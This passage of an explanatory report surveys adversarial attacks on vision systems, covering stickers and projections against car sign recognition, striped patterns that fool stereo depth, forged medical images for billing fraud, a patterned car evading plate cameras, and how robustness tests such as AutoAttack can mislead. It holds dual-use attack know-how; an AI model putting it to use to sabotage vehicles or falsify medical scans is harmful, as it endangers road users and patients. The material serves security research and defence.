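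The formulas also show that improving an attack may achieve little. A more elaborate design for appearing attacks raised the share of fooled frames by 22 percentage points, but it raised the success rate by only one or two points once memory was included, because the simpler design already succeeded almost every time. A defence needs to work at only one moment to stop a hiding attack, but it must work at every moment to stop an appearing attack.

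It is less clear that memory explains why the attacks on the cars failed, as the results for each function show.

| Car | Sign | Keeps the sign in memory? | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| Car 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| Car 2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| Car 4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

The stop-sign results suggest that memory is not the main protection, since Car 1 resisted every attack without such memory and the only car that missed a sign, Car 2, has it. The cars may have resisted attacks because their detectors differ too much from the ones on which the attacks were computed. Wang and colleagues call memory a possible major factor and say that finding the causes would take further work.

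They also did not test appearing attacks on the cars, although memory should make those easier. Posters generated by Ma and colleagues fooled the sign recognition in two production cars, which at least fits that prediction.

### Other sensors and maps

A second source of information, such as a map of legal speed limits, could compensate for an error that the tracker misses. But maps cannot explain why attacks failed in the parking-structure tests, because no map contained those temporary signs. Wang and colleagues also checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, and for 12 of them found no evidence that the feature uses anything besides the camera.

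Many self-driving systems combine cameras with LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that LiDAR could check whether a camera had missed a pedestrian. LiDAR is less useful for signs because it measures an object's shape and position and cannot read the number printed on it the way a camera does.

Even for solid objects, the check helps only if the attacker cannot fool both sensors at once. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) designed 3D-printed objects that fool both. The objects' shape affects the camera image and the laser measurements together, so a car could fail to detect one and drive into it. The attack succeeded more than 90 percent of the time across several types of object and methods of combining the sensors. Adding LiDAR therefore did not solve the problem, although making and placing a solid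 object is more work than putting up a sticker.

Combining sensors can also introduce new errors. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving* (2021) describes attacks that place an adversarial object on a vehicle's roof. Training against the attack combined with filtering the network's internal features could prevent the detector from missing objects. False detections far away were much harder to prevent, partly because the system matched camera pixels to the wrong laser points.

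### The brakes or the driver

The consequences of a false sign depend on what the car does with it. In *Signs from above*, Cyber@BGU, an Israeli university group, used a drone to project a fake speed limit sign onto a building. A Mobileye warning device in a passing Renault indicated to the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The device cannot steer, brake or accelerate, so the car would have sped up only if the driver had believed it.

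Researchers at the security company McAfee found an older Tesla feature that partly removed this barrier. They designed stickers to change how a classifier read a speed limit sign, then tried them on two 2016 Teslas with Mobileye cameras. When the stickers worked, the researchers removed them one by one to see how few they needed. A strip of black tape about 5 cm long, which extended the middle bar of the 3, was enough to make the camera read 35 mph as 85.

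The cruise control could set its speed from the sign, and the car began to accelerate. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) brought the test to a wide audience, but the 50 miles per hour in the headline is the change in the target speed. The driver braked well before the car reached 85. The attack also apparently worked only with the first version of the cruise control, and only after the driver had tapped its lever twice.

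A rule against raising the target speed by 50 mph because of one sign would have stopped this attack. It might not have stopped a smaller change, such as the one from 35 to 45 mph that McAfee's stickers had produced on a classifier in the laboratory, because plausible errors are harder to filter out than absurd ones.

The Tesla test is now mainly of historical interest. McAfee found that a 2020 vehicle with the latest Mobileye camera did not make the same mistake, although the testing was very limited. The newest Teslas then no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not seem to read speed limit signs at all. But neither Tesla nor Mobileye had announced plans to fix the older cars, so cars with the weakness stayed on the road after both companies knew about it. McAfee described the work as highly academic.

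### False distances from striped patterns

A car can also brake for no good reason when no classifier has made a mistake. Some vehicles and robots measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the size of this shift gives its distance:

*Z* = *fB*/*d*

where *Z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *B* the gap between the lenses and *d* the shift in pixels. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a gap of 12 cm, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels. The software finds this shift by looking for matching details in the two images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the images also match at shifts of 12.4 and 4.4 pixels, which correspond to distances of 6.8 and 19 metres.

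In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can use simple repeating patterns to precisely control the estimated distance. They trace the weakness to pixel sampling and calibration, which influence the match the software selects. They made obstacles seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. They also tested two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports the same basic weakness across the sensors, algorithms and AI models.

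In a driving test at a controlled site, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. This made part of the car seem closer than it was, and half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving framework. In the CARLA simulator, the attack was feasible at up to 40 km/h. Sudden braking could endanger vehicles behind.

A longer wait before braking would keep this error from triggering the brakes, but it would also delay the response to a real obstacle. At 40 km/h a car travels about 5.6 metres in half a second and 22 metres in two seconds. A tracker can take longer to confirm a distant stop sign, but emergency braking is useful only if it is quick.

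The attack needs no gradient, substitute model or other machine-learning technique, and a more robust classifier would not prevent it. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that the same failure can happen without an attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects produce similar patterns. The failure is therefore an ordinary safety problem as well as a security problem. The team's proposed defence checks how similar the competing matches are and suppresses distances that look unreliable.

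It is less certain how easily the attack works with printed patterns. Xing, Cao and colleagues found in *DepthVanish* that textures that simply repeat can mislead stereo systems in digital tests but perform poorly as physical patches, so they optimised the intervals in the pattern. The conflict with *Illusion of Depth* may be partly due to differences in spacing, or to the use of a projector in the driving test.

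Machine learning can still make such attacks less conspicuous or more versatile. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an optimised texture that covers an object's surface and, from many viewpoints, makes the object blend into the background in the system's depth estimate. The texture caused a complete set of driving software to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths.

### Are the products safer than the papers suggest?

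There is a good case that production cars are safer than published success rates suggest, at least against attackers who reuse published attacks to hide signs. An attacker facing a production car doesn't know its detector, and the patch has to work at the right distance for long enough to affect the car's behaviour. The chance of a missed stop is therefore much lower than 90 percent even if the attack succeeds on 90 percent of video frames.

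But much of this protection seems to be accidental. Carmakers have an ordinary reason to keep a speed limit in memory, because the new limit applies only once the car has passed the sign. Nothing in Wang and colleagues' findings suggests that carmakers added this memory to resist attacks, and the memory should make false signs more effective. Similarly, trackers are meant to smooth over occasional detection errors, and their settings vary widely. A manufacturer might shorten a tracker's memory to drop outdated objects sooner, without noticing that this weakens its resistance to hiding attacks.

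The protection in the 28 combinations where the attack failed counts even though it was accidental, but nobody has tested it against an attacker who takes it into account. The attacks on the production cars did not use the 2023 redesign, which raised violations from zero to about 70 percent of runs in simulation. That redesign relied on full access to the detector, so it might have failed on the cars too, but the published results cannot settle this. Appearing attacks are a more pressing gap, since an attacker may need to fool the camera only briefly if the car then remembers the false detection.

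## Who could attack, by what route and for what gain

An attack that works in a test becomes a practical danger only if someone has a reason to carry it out, can reach the scene or the image file, and has no easier way to get the same result. Attacks on stop signs usually don't meet the last condition, because an attacker has easier options.

### Why not just knock the sign over?

Gilmer and colleagues made this objection with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

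1. The attacker wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction.
2. A missing sign serves that purpose as well as a misread one.
3. Knocking the sign over or putting a bag over it takes less effort than computing a sticker, requires no knowledge of machine learning, and works in any light and from any angle.
4. Attackers choose the easiest method that works.

If this is right, nobody will use the sticker. Gilmer and colleagues add that signs also blow over in the wind and some junctions lack a sign they should have. Carmakers therefore have to build cars that can cope with a missing sign, whether or not anyone attacks signs.

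Covering a road sign with a bag is almost certainly easier than attacking it with a computed sticker. The bag hides the sign from every car, while the sticker may fail on a car whose detector differs from the one the attacker used, as most published attacks did on production cars.

Removing a sign may not serve the attacker as well as altering it. Human drivers notice a missing sign and report it, whereas stickers that look like graffiti might stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. They consider this helpful but not essential, because an attacker who cannot make a subtle change can make a crude one instead. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to keep the change invisible, and found no convincing example.

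One person can compute an adversarial pattern and thousands can print it, but this helps little with road signs. Someone still has to visit every junction, just as a vandal would to cover the signs with bags. Scale matters more when the pattern travels with the attacker, as on a car or a shirt, or when the images are files that a program can alter by the thousand.

Remote placement is a better reply. The Israeli group's drone projected a speed limit sign onto a building without touching anything, and a projected image disappears when the operator turns off the projector. The objection also covers only hiding attacks, because knocking over a sign cannot make a car brake for a pedestrian who is not there. (An attacker could throw something into the road instead, but that would stop human drivers too.)

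People who profit from a wrong reading have the strongest reason to use these attacks. A clinic that wants an insurer to pay for an operation gains nothing by destroying the X-ray. It needs the insurer's software to accept the X-ray and misread it while everything else looks normal.

Attackers may also need less skill than before, though the evidence is thin. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, runs noRecognition, a project that designs patterns to hide people and cars from surveillance software. Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports that he used AI throughout, including to build and train a model, generate patterns and pick the best ones. But the work took him a year, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), so his example does not show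 that a beginner could do the same. He also offers the finished patterns on clothes and stickers, which take no skill to use.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. The idea came from a 2022 research seminar where people from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess".

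Their evidence comes mostly from phishing and spam. They ran the study of phishing pages in which attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring. Most of the pages that confused the detector were unlike anything in its training data. They also examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing.

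Researchers usually measure the effort behind a black-box attack in queries, but the contest shows that this can mislead when people's time is the larger part of that effort. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort. The query figures may also be too optimistic, since *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* finds such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services than research papers report.

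Real systems also contain more than a model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as a series of layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block high-volume attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and few messages reach the deep-learning layer at the end. The response depends on several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer learns little from each attempt.

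A spammer has to test messages on Facebook's own servers, where Facebook can notice and block the attempts. Carmakers may not have this advantage. Someone who wants to fool a particular model of car can buy one and drive it past as many printed signs as they like, and the manufacturer may never find out. Each attempt is slow, though, and thousands would take months.

Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title, that real attackers don't compute gradients. Their findings do support the premise that attackers choose the easiest method, at least where simple tricks still work.

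### Medical images and the money that depends on them

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, argued that medicine may be unusually exposed because so much money depends on what an image appears to show. American insurers pay hospitals and doctors according to codes that record each diagnosis and treatment. Some providers "upcode" by choosing whichever codes pay most, and insurers respond by demanding test results as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to start requiring an algorithm to confirm certain diagnoses, which would let anyone able to manipulate the algorithm's output influence the payment.

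Different attackers would want different errors. A dermatologist paid for each procedure would want the software to classify harmless moles as melanoma. One dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer might want the software to miss disease. If the rules required it to pay for eye surgery whenever software confirmed diabetic eye disease, it could save money by altering images of mild cases so that the software classified them as healthy.

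The potential gain is larger in drug approval. Companies often measure how well a cancer drug works by the size of tumours on chest scans, and Finlayson and colleagues imagined a regulator requiring software to do the measuring. A company could then alter the scans so that its drug seemed to work. They cite an estimate that the median cancer drug earns $1.67 billion within four years of approval.

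A fraudster might find it easier to send in a picture of someone else's melanoma, but an insurer could catch this by checking each image against the patient's earlier ones. Retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin can be as distinctive as fingerprints. A slightly altered image of the right patient would pass that check. The fraudster could also alter only borderline cases, on which specialists often disagree, so even an expert reviewer would struggle to call the system's answer wrong.

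To see whether the attacks would work, Finlayson and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models for three diagnostic tasks: detecting diabetic eye disease, collapsed lung and melanoma. They attacked each model with patches and with PGD (20 steps, budget of 0.02). The table gives the percentage of images that the models still classified correctly.

| Images | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
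| Unaltered | 91.0 | 94.9 | 87.6 |
| PGD, with full access to the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PGD, computed on a substitute model | 0.01 | 15.1 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial patch, computed on a substitute model | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Patch cut from an ordinary medical image | 78.5 | 92.1 | 67.5 |

The substitute models had the same design as the targets, which makes transfer easier. Finlayson and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that most successful medical classifiers at the time adapted one of a few well-known networks. Attackers also face less variation than on a road, because clinics take these images from standard positions.

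The harder part is getting access to the image. To change individual pixels, the attacker has to alter the file after the scanner produces it and before the model processes it. An outsider would have to break into the hospital's systems, though *Jekyll* (2021), a paper on forged medical images, describes healthcare security as generally lacking. In the fraud scenarios, the attacker is a clinic, an insurer or a drug company that already handles the files.

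One defence is to have the scanner store a hash of each image, a short code computed from the file, which will no longer match if anyone changes a pixel. Another is to send images straight from the scanner to an independent company for analysis. Finlayson and colleagues describe how an eye doctor could get around such checks by sticking an adversarial patch on the camera's lens, so that the pattern is already in the image when the camera records it. But the same odd mark would appear in every photograph from that clinic, and anyone who looked through a few would probably notice it.

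These scenarios were hypothetical, and the models were the researchers' own. Medical fraud was already widespread without adversarial attacks. One estimate put its cost in the United States at up to $272 billion in 2011, and upcoding requires only a false claim form. Altering pixels becomes worthwhile only once software checks the image before the insurer pays, and a fraudster gains more by fooling that software as insurers come to trust it more.

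### Forged mammograms

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested tampering with a generative adversarial network, a system that learns to produce realistic images, rather than with FGSM. The network added cancerous-looking tissue to normal mammograms and removed such tissue from mammograms of women with breast cancer.

The study's diagnostic model correctly classified 363 of 438 real test images. When given altered versions of those 363, it changed its diagnosis on 251, or 69.1 percent. Removing signs of cancer changed the diagnosis on 42 of 44 images, while adding them changed it on 209 of 319. The model had missed 30 of the 74 real cancers before any images were altered, and the study is now five years old, so the percentage is of little use for judging current products.

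Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether images were real or fake, and identified between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes. Half of the images were fake and the specialists were looking for fakes, so they might well miss more in a normal working day. But Zhou and colleagues note that radiologists normally have a patient's notes and earlier scans, which can reveal that something is wrong. Studying 100 real images next to their altered versions did not obviously help the specialists, and two of the five became significantly worse at recognising real images.

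Many of these forgeries are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. If a program removes a tumour so cleanly that a radiologist also sees a healthy breast, the model's label of "healthy" is correct for the image it received. As with the convincing fake speed limit sign, a more robust classifier would not help, but storing a hash of the original image at the scanner would make the change detectable.

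FGSM and PGD leave the tumour visible, so a radiologist who looks at the image can see that the software's answer is wrong, as Zhou and colleagues point out. These attacks therefore suit a fraudster best when no person will check the image, or when the case is too borderline for a check to settle.

Measuring how far an altered image departs from the texture and structure of real medical images may offer another way to catch attacks. In *On the Feasibility of Fréchet Radiomic Distance–Constrained Adversarial Examples in Medical Imaging*, Mahmoud, Khaled and colleagues (2026) searched for changes that would fool a model while keeping this distance small. Their search did not use gradients, but adjusted a group of candidate changes and kept track of those that best combined realism with damage to the model's answer. Successful attacks became far rarer when the distance had to be 0.05 or less,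 and the researchers suggest that realism sets a basic limit on what an attacker can do.

That conclusion may be too strong, because attacks that use gradients are often better at finding small, effective changes. The limit also constrains attackers only if someone checks their images for realism. Still, an insurer could automate that check, which would make fraud harder.

### The patterned Toyota

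Licence plate cameras, though not safety systems, are the clearest case of people openly wanting to fool a vision model. Flock Safety supplies these cameras across the United States, and police use them to search for vehicles. OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) cites the campaign group DeFlock's count of at least 100 cities that have switched off cameras or cancelled contracts with Flock or similar companies. Swearingen, who says he wants people to be able to "opt out of being tracked", asked for $5,000 on Kickstarter and raised more than $40,000.

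People use easier methods here as well. OPB reports that they have been vandalising the cameras. Officials in a Wisconsin town covered them with rubbish bags after Flock refused to remove them, according to Davies (2026), in *I'm 100% certain that they were still working*. A bag stops a camera from tracking anyone, but someone has to cover each camera, and Flock warns that vandalism is a felony. Because a pattern on a car moves with the car, this is one of the few settings in which an adversarial pattern could do something that a simple method cannot.

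In August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a Flock camera. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told the news site TechCrunch. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell*, this was a single test, and Donut Media had not yet released its video.

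The details that came out in September were less impressive, and Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) called the result a "wildly impractical proof of concept". It reported that the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90 percent confidence. Swearingen said that the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75 percent, so the team tried to push the score below that. With the pattern on the bodywork, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

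Swearingen says his patterns can defeat all 11 open-source detectors he tested, over some 31 million digital trials. The commercial camera was much harder to fool. Without a count of how many times the car drove past and how often the camera missed it, there is no success rate to compare with the laboratory results.

Flock says that its system can identify a vehicle by its make, model, colour, body style, damage, roof racks and decals, so hiding the number plate alone would not be enough to avoid identification. The pattern also would not help against a person searching the footage, because a car covered in it is easy to recognise.

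Swearingen keeps the most effective patterns off the internet so that camera operators cannot train their models on them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that a defender who moves second can collect examples of the attack and learn to recognise them, while an attacker who moves second can search for whatever still gets through. Driving a wrapped car on public roads gives up some of the benefit of secrecy, because every camera that photographs the car gives its operator an example to learn from.

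### Runways and production lines

For aviation and factory inspection, we can work out who could reach the scene or the data, but we can't infer from that how well an attack would perform.

A camera that helps an aircraft land has to find the runway from several kilometres away, so an adversarial pattern would have to be huge. The formula for a stop sign's width in a car's camera also applies here. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a runway 45 metres wide appears 30 pixels wide at 3 kilometres. At that distance, a 2-metre poster is little more than one pixel wide, and a pattern would have to measure 15 metres across to appear 10 pixels wide. Airports also fence and patrol their runways, so an outsider would have trouble placing anything on one.

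The land under the approach path is easier to reach. Someone could lay out a large pattern in a field or on a warehouse roof, hoping that the software would classify it as a runway. For the attack to work, the pilots would also have to miss the error, and the other navigation instruments would have to fail to reveal it. The attack offers no obvious profit, so the main motive would be sabotage, and a saboteur who only wants to disrupt flights could fly a drone near the airport instead. Insiders with access to stored images or to the software are a separate concern, since they would not need a pattern that works from a distance.

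Production-line cameras are indoors, where outsiders rarely get near them, so the attacker with the best opportunity may be a supplier whose parts have to pass inspection. The supplier controls the surface of every part and gets paid more if the camera misses cracks or bad welds. The supplier can also learn something about what the software detects from each rejected part. In effect, the supplier can query the model without direct access to it, though only as fast as the customer returns parts.

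A supplier willing to cheat has simpler options than an adversarial pattern, such as filling a crack and painting over it or falsifying a certificate. The filled crack would deceive a human inspector too, so it would not be an adversarial example. An employee could instead raise the minimum defect size at which the system rejects a part. An adversarial pattern would make sense mainly if the customer had secured everything else and relied on the camera alone.

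### How strong the evidence is

| Industry | Route | Motive | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Stickers, posters or projections beside a public road | Sabotage or mischief, with little obvious profit | Tests on production cars, with mixed results |
| Medical billing | Image files that clinics and insurers already handle, or a patch on a lens | Getting paid for treatment, or avoiding paying for it | Strong results on researchers' own models, but hypothetical fraud |
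| Drug trials | Scans held by the company running the trial | Approval of a valuable drug | Hypothetical |
| Licence plate cameras | The attacker's own car or clothing | Privacy | Clear motive, but only partial success in a public demonstration |
| Aviation | Land under the approach path, or inside access to data | Sabotage | Inference from access only |
| Factory inspection | The surface of a supplier's parts, or inside access to data | Getting paid for faulty parts | Inference from access only |

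There appears to be no confirmed case of an adversarial example causing harm through a deployed safety system. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it concerns computer networks and cites Apruzzese for the point rather than reporting a new search.

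The absence of known attacks means less when an attack would be hard to detect. A wave of crashes at junctions with stickers on the signs would be hard to miss, but a single crash might look like an ordinary failure of the car's software, especially if someone had removed the sticker before investigators arrived. Fraud with medical images would be even harder to detect, because a successful case would leave only a plausible scan, a matching diagnosis and a paid bill.

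## Robustness shown by testing

A manufacturer that wants a classifier to withstand attacks can train it on adversarial examples, then attack the finished classifier and measure the share of test images it still gets right. This share is its robust accuracy under that attack and perturbation budget. Researchers have measured robust accuracy for hundreds of networks, and many of the early figures were far too high.

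### Training on attacks

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on both ordinary handwritten digits and FGSM images, computing new FGSM images against the current version of the network throughout training. This reduced a maxout network's error rate on FGSM images with a budget of 0.25 from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. The error rate on ordinary digits also fell, from 1.14 to 0.78 percent in the larger of two networks.

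The remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4 percent, so a system that rejected only low-confidence answers would probably have accepted many of them.

Training on random noise barely helped. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on images with each pixel moved up or down at random by the full budget, and it still failed on 86.2 percent of FGSM images. Another, trained on images with each pixel moved by a random amount within the budget, failed on 90.4 percent. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out, so this training rarely includes a difficult image.

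Adversarial training is a contest between an attacker, who changes the images, and the network, which changes its weights. In symbols, the aim is to find

min over θ of E[ max over δ of *J*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, *y* is the correct label of image *x*, *J* is the loss and E is the average over the training images. The attacker chooses the change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε, to maximize the loss. Training then adjusts the weights to minimize that maximum loss.

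The three-pixel stop sign shows how adversarial training can change what a classifier learns. The original classifier used the weights 4, −2 and 1, and its loss rose from 0.37 to 0.71 under FGSM with a budget of 0.12. Suppose a second classifier multiplies the first pixel by 2, ignores the other two and subtracts 0.6. Its loss is 0.44 on the unaltered image and 0.53 under the same attack. Ordinary training would favor the first classifier, and adversarial training would favor the second. The second does slightly worse on normal images because it relies less on the pixels.

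Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so developers approximate it with FGSM or PGD. They usually use ten steps of PGD, which makes each round of training take about nine times as much computation as normal, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. FGSM takes much less computation, but a network trained with it can learn to resist only that attack.

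### Passing a weak test

When Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, they found an early sign that robustness tests can mislead. Their networks became robust to single-step attacks, but some classified adversarial images more accurately than unaltered ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to an image, and the networks had learned to infer the label from the pattern of that change, an effect the paper calls label leaking.

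*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) compares networks under weak and strong attacks. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly when attacks in testing could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Training | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 81.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PGD, budget 8 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
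| FGSM, budget 8 | 67.0 | 33.5 | 27.5 | 26.0 |
| FGSM, budget 8, collapsed | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM, budget 16 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Someone who tested only with FGSM would choose one of the last two networks, which have no resistance to PGD. The last one does better on FGSM images than on unaltered images, as the ImageNet networks did.

A good result at a small budget does not rule out a collapse at a larger one. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained with FGSM at a budget of 4 had 61.58 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at that budget. Networks trained the same way at a budget of 8 had 0.00 percent, although they still classified 84.89 percent of unaltered images correctly.

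How robust a trained network turns out to be also depends partly on chance. Pan found that one of the strongest fast training methods collapsed in about half of its runs, while none of four runs collapsed with an added safeguard. A test result therefore applies only to the trained network that was tested, and a manufacturer that retrains its classifier on new data has to repeat the test, even if it uses the same method.

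### Gradients that mislead the attacker

PGD can also fail because the defence has made the gradient useless. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All were supposed to withstand attackers with full access to the model, but none had a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, as the paper calls them, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

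Some of the defences included a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose the three-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and FGSM changes nothing. An attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when running the classifier but ignoring it when computing the gradient. If each pixel can change by up to 0.16, the pixels then move from 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to 0.44, 0.66 and 0.24. These round to 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, and the probability of "stop sign" drops from 69 to 35 percent, so the classifier is still vulnerable even though the rounding blocks ordinary FGSM.

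Other defences changed the image at random before classifying it, so the gradient differed each time. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random changes, the same method that makes printed patches work from different viewpoints. A third group of defences passed the image through many repeated calculations, which made the gradient shrink almost to zero or become extremely large. Athalye and colleagues reformulated the problem so that they did not have to follow the gradient through all of these calculations.

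Five of the seven defences had an accuracy of 5 percent or less after the attacks, not counting any adversarial training their designers had added. The partly broken defence kept 55 percent accuracy on handwritten digits. Of all nine defences, the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained with PGD did best on CIFAR-10, with 47 percent, and the attack results did not contradict what its designers had reported.

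Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack test has gone wrong:

- FGSM does better than PGD.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with full access.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

The last sign appeared in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers that read marks on ballot papers. One repeated-step attack could set every pixel to any value. This should have reduced accuracy to zero, but one classifier was still 16 percent accurate.

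### The standard test and its leaderboard

AutoAttack makes this kind of mistake less likely by combining four attacks, listed in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps those that help, so it needs no gradient. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Developers do not have to tune any settings, so they are less likely to weaken the test by accident.

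RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Its organisers set it up because, after more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness, it was still unclear which methods worked. They exclude some kinds of model, such as those whose gradients are zero. They also welcome results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, because developers might otherwise tune their defences to AutoAttack.

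*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust networks on the leaderboard with ordinary ones. The table is current as of July 2026, and all figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| | CIFAR-10, budget 8 | ImageNet, budget 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most robust network, under AutoAttack | 75.28 | 62.12 |
| The same network, unaltered images | 93.6 | 78.80 |
| Best ordinary network, unaltered images | 99.5 | 91.0 |

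Both records date from 2024, as do the newest entries on the leaderboard, so better networks may exist elsewhere.

The loss of ordinary accuracy looks small on CIFAR-10, at 5.9 percentage points. But it means 6.4 errors per 100 unaltered images instead of 0.5, or about 13 times as many. On ImageNet, errors rise from 9 to 21 per 100. This comparison overstates the cost of adversarial training itself, because the best ordinary networks also have different designs. When Bunzel matched each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. (These averages include older and weaker robust networks, which is why the CIFAR-10 figure is higher than the record holder's 5.9.)

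Like the losses in fog, this drawback could outweigh the benefit for a car, which passes ordinary signs all day and may never pass an attacked one.

The two record networks use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024). The method adds a step to networks that have already been through adversarial training, replacing any internal value close to its average with the average. This blocks small disturbances, and it raised robust accuracy from 73.71 to 75.28 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56 to 62.12 percent on ImageNet. The step has a gradient of zero near the average, much like rounding, so some of the gain may come from making the attacker's search harder. Square Attack partly checks for this because it does not use gradients.

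### An upper limit on robustness

An attack can miss harmful changes, so the true robust accuracy on a set of test images may be lower than the measured figure, but not higher. For one training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, accuracy was 51.31 percent under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43 percent under AutoAttack, so the PGD figure was a correct upper limit but overestimated robust accuracy by almost 9 points.

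Testing more images does not solve this problem. With 10,000 images, random variation in which images are selected typically moves a result of 75 percent by less than one point either way. A confidence interval based on the number of images covers only this variation and does not account for what a better attack would find.

The strength of an attack can depend on the software used to run it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compares 102 attacks. One of AutoAttack's versions of PGD was close to the best available in two implementations but much weaker in a third, from the programming library ART. A test report that names the attack but not the implementation is therefore incomplete.

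*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) describes sets of attacks that look for the smallest change to each image that fools a network. With a limit on the change to each pixel, these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 networks. The networks' robustness rankings also depended on the budget, which is the largest change allowed. On ImageNet, all ten networks shifted by at least two places when the budget moved away from the standard value. A manufacturer that picks the top network at a budget of 4 may therefore not be picking the most robust one at 2 or 8.

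Results also depend on the kind of change allowed. *Auto-ART* (2026) recommends testing with several kinds of limit on the change, since using only one can hide serious failures. Even the leading attacks give different results when the attacker may change only a few pixels but by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares two of these attacks on ImageNet with a limit of 50 pixels, and their results for one network differ by 9.8 points.

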